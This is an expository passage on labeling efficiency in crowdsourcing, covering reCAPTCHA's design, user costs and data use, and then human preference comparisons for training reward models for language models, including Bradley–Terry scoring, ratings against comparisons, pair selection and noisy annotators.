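The fast method's lower recall matters less when it is easy to find more candidates. If one candidate in ten is correct, the usual method takes about 53 seconds per correct image found and the fast method about six, so the fast method is still almost nine times as fast. For the test class "person riding a motorcycle", using ten workers per image raised the fast method's recall to the usual method's level and still took only a fifth of the time.

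This method suits search results partly because most of them are wrong. Workers miss many correct images when these appear more often than about once every 400 milliseconds. At ten images per second, a correct image appears on average once per second if 10% of the results are correct, but once every 200 milliseconds if half are, which is too fast.

Krishna and colleagues also combined fast answers with group questions to sort 20,000 ImageNet images into 200 classes, with 97% precision and 82% recall. They put the cost at $228, compared with $11,333 for asking about every class at normal speed. The larger figure is an estimate that assumes only one answer per question, though they say the normal method would use three workers.

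Fast answers work much less well for finding outliers. When workers had to react to any image without a dog, recall fell to 31%. Slowing the stream to two images per second raised recall to 90%, but then the method saved only about half the usual time. Workers can notice a dog at once, but they have to search the whole picture to be sure there isn't one.

The method also favours typical examples. Of the images that workers missed, 72% were unusual for their class, so a collection of dogs made this way would probably have many labradors but too few otterhounds. The tests did not include classes as similar as two terrier breeds. A tenth of a second may be enough to recognise a dog, but it is probably too short to tell similar breeds apart by details such as whether the ears fold over.

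## reCAPTCHA: image questions answered by the public

The ImageNet team paid its workers, but the makers of reCAPTCHA got answers for free by building the questions into a security check that websites use to help keep out automated programs.

A CAPTCHA is a task that people can do and computers can't. In early versions, people typed a few distorted letters before they could open an email account or buy a concert ticket. In 2007 Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that people solved at least 60 million of these a day at about ten seconds each, which adds up to more than 150,000 hours of work every day. Von Ahn's team replaced the random letters with words that software had failed to read in old books and newspapers.

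### One known word and one unknown word

Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, describe the procedure in the journal *Science*:

1. **Find the difficult words.** Two text-recognition programs read a scanned page. If they disagree about a word, or the word isn't in an English dictionary, it goes to people.
2. **Add a control word.** The user sees the unknown word and a word with a known answer, in random order.
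3. **Check the control word.** If the user types it correctly, the software lets them through and records their other answer as a guess at the unknown word.
4. **Count the votes.** Each person's guess counts as one vote and each program's as half a vote. A reading needs 2.5 votes, so two people who agree with one of the programs are enough.
5. **Make new control words.** If the first three people agree with each other but with neither program, the word becomes a control word for other users.

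Users had little chance of telling which word was the test, because both programs had failed to read the control words too. In effect, each user answered a class-label question in which any dictionary word could be the class, without seeing the programs' guesses.

About 68% of the words needed only two people's answers. To measure accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues had professionals transcribe 50 *New York Times* articles containing 24,080 words. reCAPTCHA got 99.1% of the words right, compared with 83.5% for one of the programs alone. reCAPTCHA made 216 errors, and the professionals' transcripts originally contained 189.

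Most of those words were easy ones that no user saw. In books, about a quarter of the words went to users, and the programs almost always read the others correctly. If the same was true of the articles, reCAPTCHA transcribed roughly 97% of the difficult words correctly. The most common errors occurred when the programs divided the page into words incorrectly, which users couldn't fix.

In reCAPTCHA's first year, people solved 1.2 billion tests and deciphered 440 million words, about as many difficult words as 17,600 books contain. Each word took 2.7 tests, or about 36 seconds of people's time at 13 seconds per test. Users typed only a quarter of each book, but this took more than four times the combined time two professional typists would need to each type the whole book.

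reCAPTCHA took little extra human time only because people were already spending time on CAPTCHAs. An ordinary CAPTCHA took 13.5 seconds on average, and reCAPTCHA's second word added no measurable delay.

### From words to image grids

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009. *Are you a robot?* (Shet, 2014) reported that software could by then read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Google therefore began to let most users through after they ticked a box, while its software analysed their behaviour for signs of automation. If the software could not tell whether a user was human, Google could ask them to select, for example, all the cats in a grid of images.

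Many later grids use street scenes. Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* describes them as Google Street View photographs in which users look for things like traffic lights and bicycles. In another version, the grid divides a single photograph, and users click every square that contains part of the object, so their answers also show roughly where it is.

"Select all images with a bus" is a filter question, like those in ImageNet's grids, because it names the class and several tiles may qualify. An outlier question would show eight buses and a lorry and ask which one doesn't belong. It would make a poor security check, since a program could guess the answer one time in nine, whereas the filter question's nine yes/no decisions have 512 possible answers.

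Shet doesn't explain how Google grades the grids, but a grid could mix known and unknown tiles, as the earlier test did with words. The user would have to label the known tiles correctly, and the software would count their answers on the others as votes. The table shows the trade-off for nine tiles if a program selects or skips each one at random.

| Known tiles | Chance that the program passes | New answers per grid |
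|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 2 |
| 5 | 3% | 4 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6 |

Von Ahn and colleagues cite a convention that a program should pass the test no more than one time in 10,000. To meet it against random guessing, a grid would need 14 tiles with known answers, whereas the typed test needed only one control word, drawn from more than 100,000. A grid that collects many new labels is therefore a weak test unless the user has to solve several grids or the software also takes the user's behaviour into account.

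Asirra, an earlier image CAPTCHA, corresponds to the top row of the table. Users had to tell cats from dogs in photographs from animal shelters. The shelters already knew which were which, so every photograph could test users without further labeling. The shelters benefited because users could adopt an animal they liked.

Asirra depended on other people to supply labelled photographs, whereas reCAPTCHA could turn its users' answers into new control words. But a shared mistake can then become part of the test. If the first three people misread a word the same way, later users who read it correctly will fail. The same could happen with tiles if most people count the pole as part of a traffic light.

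### What happens to the answers

Google wrote in *Easy on humans*, a page promoting reCAPTCHA, that every solved CAPTCHA helps digitize text, annotate images and build machine-learning datasets, and that this work helps improve maps.

There is little evidence that the answers also train driverless cars, although many people assume they do, and TechRadar's *Captcha if you can*, for example, presents this as fact. In an undated article, Mark Healy calls it "confirmed" that the answers train the cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, but then reports that Waymo declined to confirm it. The engineers he quotes, who worked elsewhere, found the idea plausible. In 2021 a Google spokesperson denied it and said that the answers were only used to improve Google Maps.

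Sheik (2026), in *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor*, announced that from April 2, 2026 Google would use reCAPTCHA data only to provide the service and keep it effective against new threats. According to Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the service's terms already included this limit. If the data includes clicks on tiles, Google could still use the clicks to improve the test but not to label photographs for Maps.

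Google is more specific with volunteers who use a separate tool. It tells them that their answers help verify labels on images used to train models for its photo and image-search products, and that it shares some of the verified labels with researchers.

### What the answers cost users

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, in *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* (2025), timed people at the University of California, Irvine, as they created accounts or reset passwords. The 3,625 participants, nearly all of them students, didn't know they were in a study. The table compares their results with those of an earlier study on Mechanical Turk and with von Ahn and colleagues' figures for words.

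| Test | People | Average seconds | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | Website users | 13.1 | 96% |
| Image grids | Mechanical Turk workers | 14–26 | 71–81% |
| Image grids | University users | 10.3 | 93% |
| Checkbox only | University users | 1.9 | 80% |

The other 20% of university users had to solve a grid after ticking the box. The timing records didn't show who got one, so Searles and colleagues assumed that the slowest 20% did. They used Google's easy setting and excluded times over a minute. Their participants were also mostly young and close to the university's network, so the average user probably takes longer.

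A grid took about 8.4 seconds to solve, excluding the time for the checkbox. For a grid of nine tiles, that is just under a second per tile, slightly faster than the 1.1 seconds per image in the repeat of ImageNet's checking. If only four of the nine tiles are unknown, each new answer takes about two seconds of a user's time. Google pays nothing for that time, though it has to run the service. Of the 66 survey respondents who had solved grids, 41% found them annoying or very annoying.

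Searles and colleagues estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA in total:

| Version | Years | Tests per day | Average seconds | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 5 | 100 million | 9.8 | 497 million |
| Checkbox and grids | 9 | 100 million | 3.53 | 322 million |

At $7.50 an hour, this time would be worth $6.1 billion. Searles and colleagues call the estimate a lower bound, but it assumes that the number of tests per day stayed at a 2010 figure for 14 years. It also assumes that users worldwide were as fast as those at one university, and that the same share of them got grids.

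Most of those hours were not added by annotation. On the same assumptions, people spent about 188 million hours on sessions with image grids. Ticking a checkbox produces no labels, and the tiles with known answers would be needed for security anyway. For the two-word test, the fairest estimate of the extra time is close to zero, because an ordinary CAPTCHA took just as long.

Searles and colleagues also value the labels at $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion. They assume that each of about 250 billion tests produced one label that Google could sell at the market price. But a difficult word took 2.7 tests to decipher, and a grid can produce several new answers or none, so the number of usable labels is very uncertain.

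### When machines can answer too

Programs have been able to solve many of the grids for years. Searles and colleagues cite one from 2016 that solved 70.8% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges and one from 2020 that solved 85%, more than the Mechanical Turk workers did. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, leaves out ordinary image classification because even simple models can do it.

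Recent tests use a wider range of puzzles, many of which require dragging or clicking things in the right order:

- In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), a specially trained model solved 84.2% of a mixed set, compared with 56.8% for GPT-5.4.
- In *HLL* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score across ten kinds of puzzle. Its remaining errors included selecting icons in order and rearranging a board.

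A model can identify every object and still fail to move a slider to the right place, so these scores don't measure how well the models recognise buses. AI companies have also released stronger models since these tests.

Better image recognition makes the answers less valuable as labels. If a model classifies 90% of the tiles correctly, a person's correct answer adds about 0.47 bits on average. At 99%, it adds only 0.08 bits. Google could show people only the tiles that its models classify with low confidence, but those may be hard for people too, as Wang and Vasconcelos found with birds.

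The answers also become less trustworthy, because passing the known tiles no longer shows that a person answered the unknown ones. Google shows grids to users whose behaviour looks suspicious, so programs probably account for a larger share of these answers than of website traffic as a whole. If three copies of the same model agree about a tile, the software may count three votes, although the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

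Von Ahn and colleagues pointed out that anyone who wrote a program to pass the word test would have built a better text reader. They calculated that a program able to read a share p of the test words would raise the accuracy of text recognition on scanned books by 0.04p, or four percentage points if it could read them all. But it would also remove most of the need for people to read the words.

Google has since added a challenge that doesn't depend on recognising images and doesn't produce labels. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a QR code that websites can use to check for a human when an AI agent's behaviour looks fraudulent.

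## Human preferences used to train language models

Developers of language models rely on preference comparisons, asking people which of two responses is better, because no answer key exists for whether a chatbot has explained something well. Software can check answers about photographs of buses, by contrast, because people have already labelled many such photographs.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. A reward model trained on many such choices can then score responses that nobody has judged. Further training makes the language model more likely to write responses with high scores.

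### From choices to scores

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank things, such as sports teams, from the results of paired contests. The chance that people prefer response A to response B is

e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

Suppose a user asks how to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. Response A describes the ears and scores 2, while Response B says only that the breeds look alike and scores 1. The formula gives 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), so we would expect people to choose A about 73% of the time. That figure would be 88% if the scores were two points apart and 50% if they were equal.

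Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit people's choices. If the model first scores A at 0.5 and B at 1, the formula gives A a 38% chance of being picked. When a person picks A, the loss is −ln 0.38, or 0.97, and training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once A is one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. For a robot or a game-playing program, people compare whole sequences of actions. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) adds up the scores of all the steps in each sequence and applies the same formula to the totals.

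*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with the formula's use on a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each model was in about 26,000 of them, which is plenty for estimating its score. In reward-model training, people usually compare each response with only one other. A single choice gives little information about a response's score, so the reward model has to predict the score from the text, which means each choice also affects the scores of similar responses.

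### Ranking several responses

An annotator who reads and ranks K responses produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs with a known winner, which is six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected comparisons this way in 2022, according to Dsouza and Kovatchev's *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025). The annotators also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and made yes/no judgments about problems such as toxicity. Dsouza and Kovatchev write that most work since 2022 and 2023 has trained reward models only on choices between two responses.

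The pairs from a ranking aren't independent. Six separate pairwise choices among four responses could come out in 64 ways, but there are only 24 possible rankings, so a ranking gives at most 4.6 bits rather than 6. With nine responses, the 36 pairs give at most 18.5 bits. One mistake can also make several pairs wrong, as when a person overlooks a false statement in the worst of four responses and ranks that response first, which reverses three of the six pairs. Software that counts every pair as separate evidence will therefore overstate the certainty of its estimates of what people prefer.

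Ranking may still save time, as it did with images, because much of the work is reading. But an annotator comparing four long responses may have to reread some of them, so the best number of responses to show depends on the task here too.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult query, and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, an increase of only 9%. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and the two versions formed a new pair. This produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. But the annotators marked only the original passages, so the extra pairs are useful only if the rewritten versions are better.

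Robot researchers have a similar problem with recordings. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) points out that a person has to watch two recordings to give at most one bit of information. In its method, the person watches one recording and says how the robot should change what it did. A comment such as "move more slowly" identifies what to improve, which a choice between two recordings doesn't.

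### Ratings against comparisons

Instead of comparing responses, people could rate each one from 1 to 5. A rating gives an absolute level, and any two unequal ratings also give a comparison. The main argument for asking people to compare is that comparing is easier, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says is generally true.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked people how well captions described images. Gooding, Kochmar and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative judgments are more consistent than binary classification for labelling word complexity*, had people either mark the difficult words in a sentence or rank words by difficulty. Dsouza and Kovatchev had people rate and compare chatbot responses.

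The table shows agreement between annotators as kappa, which is 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. For captions and chatbot responses, the researchers turned each person's ratings into preferences before calculating kappa.

| Task | People | Seconds, one at a time | Seconds, comparing | Agreement, one at a time | Agreement, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
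| Captions of different images | 8 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Captions of the same image | 8 | 10.2 | 9.5 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Difficult words (time per sentence) | 30 | 38.7 | 28.8 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Chatbot responses | 33 | not timed | not timed | 0.38 | 0.40 |

#### Captions

Minni and colleagues write in their abstract that comparisons were faster, but they report in their results that the difference was not significant. Only five of the eight participants were faster at comparing captions of different images than at rating, and four were faster with captions of the same image. One participant took 18 seconds per rating, far longer than most. Without that person, the averages are 9.0 seconds for rating and 8.9 and 9.1 for the two kinds of comparison.

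Comparing captions requires reading two of them, which probably cancels most of the time saved by not choosing a number. Minni and colleagues cite a study of paintings in which rating took 27 seconds and comparing took 10. They suggest that comparison saves more time when the judgment is harder. Another possible reason is that people can take in a second painting faster than they can read a second text.

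People agreed more when comparing captions than when rating them, but some of the comparisons were easy. Each caption already had an average rating from an earlier group of people. These averages differed by 2.6 points on average in pairs with different images, compared with about 1.6 points between the captions that people rated one at a time. In pairs with the same image, the gap was only 1.2 points, and people still agreed more than when rating. That result is more convincing, though it comes from eight people and ten questions.

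Minni and colleagues also trained one model on the average ratings of 9,988 captions and another on 9,988 comparisons. The two models ranked new captions almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.81 for ratings and 0.80 for comparisons. The researchers derived the comparisons from the average ratings, each of which combined about four people's answers, so a single person's choices would contain more mistakes.

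#### Difficult words

Gooding and colleagues found the largest gains, but the two tasks weren't equivalent. People who marked difficult words had to search the whole sentence and find at least three. Those who ranked words got a list that the researchers had chosen using other annotators' marks from an earlier project, so the 29 seconds don't include finding the words. The lists also deliberately mixed easy and hard words, such as "trip" and "politicizing", which makes it easier to agree on an order. Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that the screens differed as well.

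#### Chatbot responses

Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment is the most relevant to language models, and it found no clear advantage for comparing responses over rating them. The same students did both for the same 720 pairs of responses, at different times and in a different order. Two annotators gave the same preference for 59% of pairs when they compared the responses and for 54% when the researchers worked out preferences from ratings. But annotators also contradicted each other outright, with one preferring A and the other B, more often when comparing (19% of pairs) than when rating (14%).

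Changing the format also changed which pairs caused disagreement. Only about a quarter of the pairs that strongly divided annotators in one format did so in the other. Individual annotators gave the same preference in both formats only 60% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and comparisons may measure different things.

Ordinary inconsistency could explain much of this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared the same chatbot responses in two sessions, in the same format both times, and preferred the same one in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" answers. But the percentages imply 46 "much better" answers and 29 "slightly better" ones, so the gap between 74% and 59% could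 be due to chance.

#### Subjective text

Comparison should help most when people apply different standards. A strict moderator may call most online comments toxic and a lenient one very few, even if both would rank them the same way. In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023), simulated workers either voted on whether each of 512 items had some quality, with three votes per item, or compared random pairs. Comparisons gave more accurate labels from the same number of answers when the workers' standards varied widely. The two methods did about equally well when workers had similar standards but saw the items differently.

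However, the same number of answers can take different amounts of work. Narimanzadeh and colleagues also asked real crowd workers which of two Twitter conversations showed more disagreement. Reviews by eight of these workers gave a median time of 44.5 seconds per answer. Nobody timed votes on single conversations, but a worker would have had only half as much to read. If a vote takes half as long, a team can collect twice as many votes as comparisons in the same time.

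This trial used 1,640 answers to cover every pair of 41 conversations twice. At 44.5 seconds per answer, that is half an hour of work per conversation. A larger project wouldn't need to compare every pair, because the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to N log N for N items. Doubling a large collection therefore slightly more than doubles the work, while the number of possible pairs roughly quadruples.

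Ratings can be inconsistent. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people gave a continuous score while watching a program play games, and their scores for nearly identical moments often differed widely. *TaP* (2025) reports the opposite problem with language models used as annotators, which often gave similar responses the same score. Comparing the responses cost more but separated them better.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

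Preference comparisons, like match questions, are more informative when the options are chosen carefully. An annotator's choice is predictable when one response is obviously better, and it provides little information about what people value when the two are almost identical.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a response's score is the number of useful facts it contains, and the team wants to estimate how much a fact is worth. If two responses differ by x points and people prefer the better one with probability p, one answer provides x²p(1 − p) of Fisher information, which measures how precisely the answers determine an estimate and is not a number of bits.

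| Difference in score | People who prefer the better response | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 |

The most useful pairs are therefore fairly clear ones, not the closest calls. This is convenient, because people also answer clear pairs more consistently.

Real responses differ in many ways at once, so *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) extends the calculation to the long lists of numbers inside a reward model and chooses sets of pairs that differ in as many useful ways as possible. The paper compares eight methods on three language models. Its own method gave better and more stable results than choosing the pairs the reward model was least sure of, and did best when the reward model was retrained after every 125 answers rather than every 1,000.

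In these tests, an existing reward model answered the questions instead of people, with random errors that became more common as the scores got closer. Real annotators may also make mistakes for other reasons, such as preferring a longer response without checking its facts. Pairs that confuse the model may also confuse people, as the bird photographs did in Wang and Vasconcelos's experiment. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also studies how to choose pairs, and it too uses a language model as the annotator. The model scores each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, so the comparisons are derived from ratings.

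Closely matched pairs are more useful when each item needs its own score. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items and paired them in rounds, as in a chess tournament, choosing the pairs whose outcomes were hardest to predict. This method needed fewer than 2,500 answers on average, and random pairs did better only after more than 17,500. However, each item appeared up to 50 times in those 2,500 answers, whereas most responses used to train a reward model appear only once. Annotators also have to wait between rounds, while a team can prepare random pairs in advance.

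#### Responses to different prompts

Developers normally compare two responses to the same prompt. In simulations, Sun and colleagues got better reward models by comparing responses to different prompts. The gain was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and it shrank when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt. Two randomly chosen responses to a prompt were about as close in quality as pairs chosen for similarity, so the responses in ordinary comparisons may often be too close in quality to improve a reward model much.

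It is less clear that people could answer such questions well. A reward model again took the place of the annotators, and it can score any response on a single scale, whereas a person would have to decide whether an explanation of terriers' ears is better than a summary of a novel. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people find it hard to compare sequences of actions from very different situations. Minni and colleagues' participants had no trouble comparing captions of different images, but captions are short, and most of those pairs differed clearly in quality.

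#### Which pair is easier to judge?

People can also help choose the pairs. In *Comparing Comparisons*, a 2024 workshop paper, a person sees two pairs of recordings, says which pair is easier to compare, and then picks the better recording in that pair. The first answer shows how strong the preference is, because the two scores are probably further apart in the easier pair.

An ordinary choice between two items doesn't show how strong the preference is. With the Bradley–Terry formula, software can estimate strength only from how often people choose each item, or from choices about similar items. The new question gives up to two bits of information, but the person has to look at four recordings, and two ordinary comparisons of those recordings could give as much. Any saving therefore has to come from letting people skip the harder pair. *Comparing Comparisons* reports promising results in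 standard tests. A simpler way to measure strength is to offer answers such as "much better" and "slightly better", as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

### Where preferences differ from matches

Match answers save work through transitivity, but preferences don't always follow it. Suppose three people rank a short response, a thorough one and a funny one:

- The first person prefers short, then thorough, then funny.
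- The second prefers thorough, then funny, then short.
- The third prefers funny, then short, then thorough.

Two of the three people prefer short to thorough, and two prefer thorough to funny. Software that applied transitivity would conclude that most people prefer short to funny, but two prefer funny. Nobody has made a mistake here, whereas a contradiction like this among match answers would prove that at least one answer was wrong.

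The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent such a cycle. Each response wins one comparison and loses one, so all three get the same score, and the formula predicts an even split for every pair instead of the actual two-to-one split. The formula also builds in a form of transitivity. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the scores imply that 88% prefer A to C. A team can test this by having people compare some of the pairs whose results the scores already predict.

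Even consistent preferences leave more questions unanswered than matches do. If A is better than both B and C, B could still be better or worse than C.

A question about preferences may also have no right answer, as when people pick the odd one out by general resemblance. If two people disagree about whether a response should be brief, both may be right about what they want, and a majority vote hides the minority's preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite research in which reward models that learn to distinguish groups of users with different preferences did 10% to 25% better than existing methods.

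#### Better is not the same as good enough

A preference doesn't show whether either response is acceptable, just as a match doesn't name the class. Someone choosing between two false explanations of terriers' ears may pick the clearer one. A score of 3 also has no fixed meaning, because the formula depends only on the difference between scores, and adding ten points to every response's score would leave its predictions unchanged.

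Narimanzadeh and colleagues turn their scores into labels by setting the average score to zero and labeling every item above zero as having the quality being measured. If nine in ten comments in a collection were toxic, this rule would label only about half of them toxic. The problem doesn't appear in their simulation because the simulation defines the correct labels by the same average.

An expert could supply the missing standard, much as the dog team's expert names each finished group. If a reward model has put 1,000 responses in the right order, the expert can find where the acceptable ones begin by checking about ten, starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. Real scores contain errors, so the expert would have to check more responses near the boundary. Annotators could also have the option to mark both responses as unacceptable.

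#### Outlier questions about responses

An outlier question could help find errors in a language model's responses. If a model answers the same question five times and four of the answers say that a Norfolk terrier's ears fold over, a person asked which answer differs could quickly pick out the fifth. But the different answer might be the only correct one. The batch also needs to contain exactly one outlier. Because free text can differ in tone, length or content, the question would have to name the aspect that matters.

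Some research on robots and other agents also uses questions about groups. In *Promptable Behaviors* (2023), people compare two groups of recordings and choose the group they prefer. The paper argues that a clear difference between groups is easier to judge than a difference between two single recordings. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people also compare behaviours in groups. People state preferences in both methods, rather than picking out the item that doesn't belong.

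### When the choices are unreliable

One way to handle inconsistent choices is to change how the reward model learns. Sun and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers in place of Bradley–Terry models. If a person prefers A to B, the software labels A a winner and B a loser, and the classifier learns to predict the label from each response on its own. It then scores a new response by how much it resembles past winners.

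This discards which responses were compared with each other. An excellent response that loses to a slightly better one gets the same label as a terrible response. Yet the classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models when the annotator made many mistakes, though they did worse when fewer than about 10% of the choices were wrong. Sun and colleagues measured this by having each reward model pick the best of 500 responses and scoring its pick with another reward model.

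Human choices may well be in the range where classifiers do better. If people depart from their usual preference equally often on every pair, repeating the same choice 68% of the time implies that they depart from it in about 20% of their answers. This rough estimate comes from 75 comparisons and assumes that nobody switched to "about the same". It counts only a person's own inconsistency, not disagreement between people.

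#### Using comparisons to repair examples

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) argue that unreliable comparisons have a better use. Language models usually learn first from example responses that people wrote, then from comparisons. For the second stage, Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

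In most of the tests, a small language model with a high error rate wrote the examples and made the comparisons used to train a larger one. The tasks were mathematics problems, database queries and general instructions. After the first stage of training, the larger model did better than the examples it had learned from. DPO then improved it little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

The reason seems to be a conflict over how much DPO should change the model. A setting controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Letting it move far means it learns the annotator's mistakes, but keeping it close preserves the errors it learned from the examples. With reliable comparisons there was no such conflict, and larger changes gave better results.

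Ye and colleagues' alternative uses the same kind of comparison to improve the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask an annotator to compare each new response with the existing example.
4. Replace the example if the annotator prefers the new response, but change no more than 15% of the examples in one round.
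5. Train a new model from scratch on the updated examples, and repeat.

Replacing old examples with new responses without asking anyone made the models worse. An annotator who is asked only has to choose between the two and doesn't have to write anything. Suppose that only the new response is right for 15% of the prompts, and only the old example is right for another 15%. An annotator who picks the right one 60% of the time corrects 9% of the examples and spoils 6%, so the share of correct examples still rises by three percentage points.

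This method beat DPO in all four tests with simulated annotators. Each new model starts fresh, so it can change a lot without building on the previous model's errors.

Ye and colleagues then tried it with crowd workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 examples and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method, instead described a forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker replaced this with a correct explanation from the model. Over two rounds, repairing the examples improved the model more than DPO did.

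The human test provides more evidence about poor examples than about poor comparisons. Its results most resembled the simulation with unreliable examples but accurate comparisons, and Ye and colleagues conclude that people could still compare these responses fairly well under time pressure. They did not test the more common arrangement with a separate reward model, which wrong choices may affect differently.
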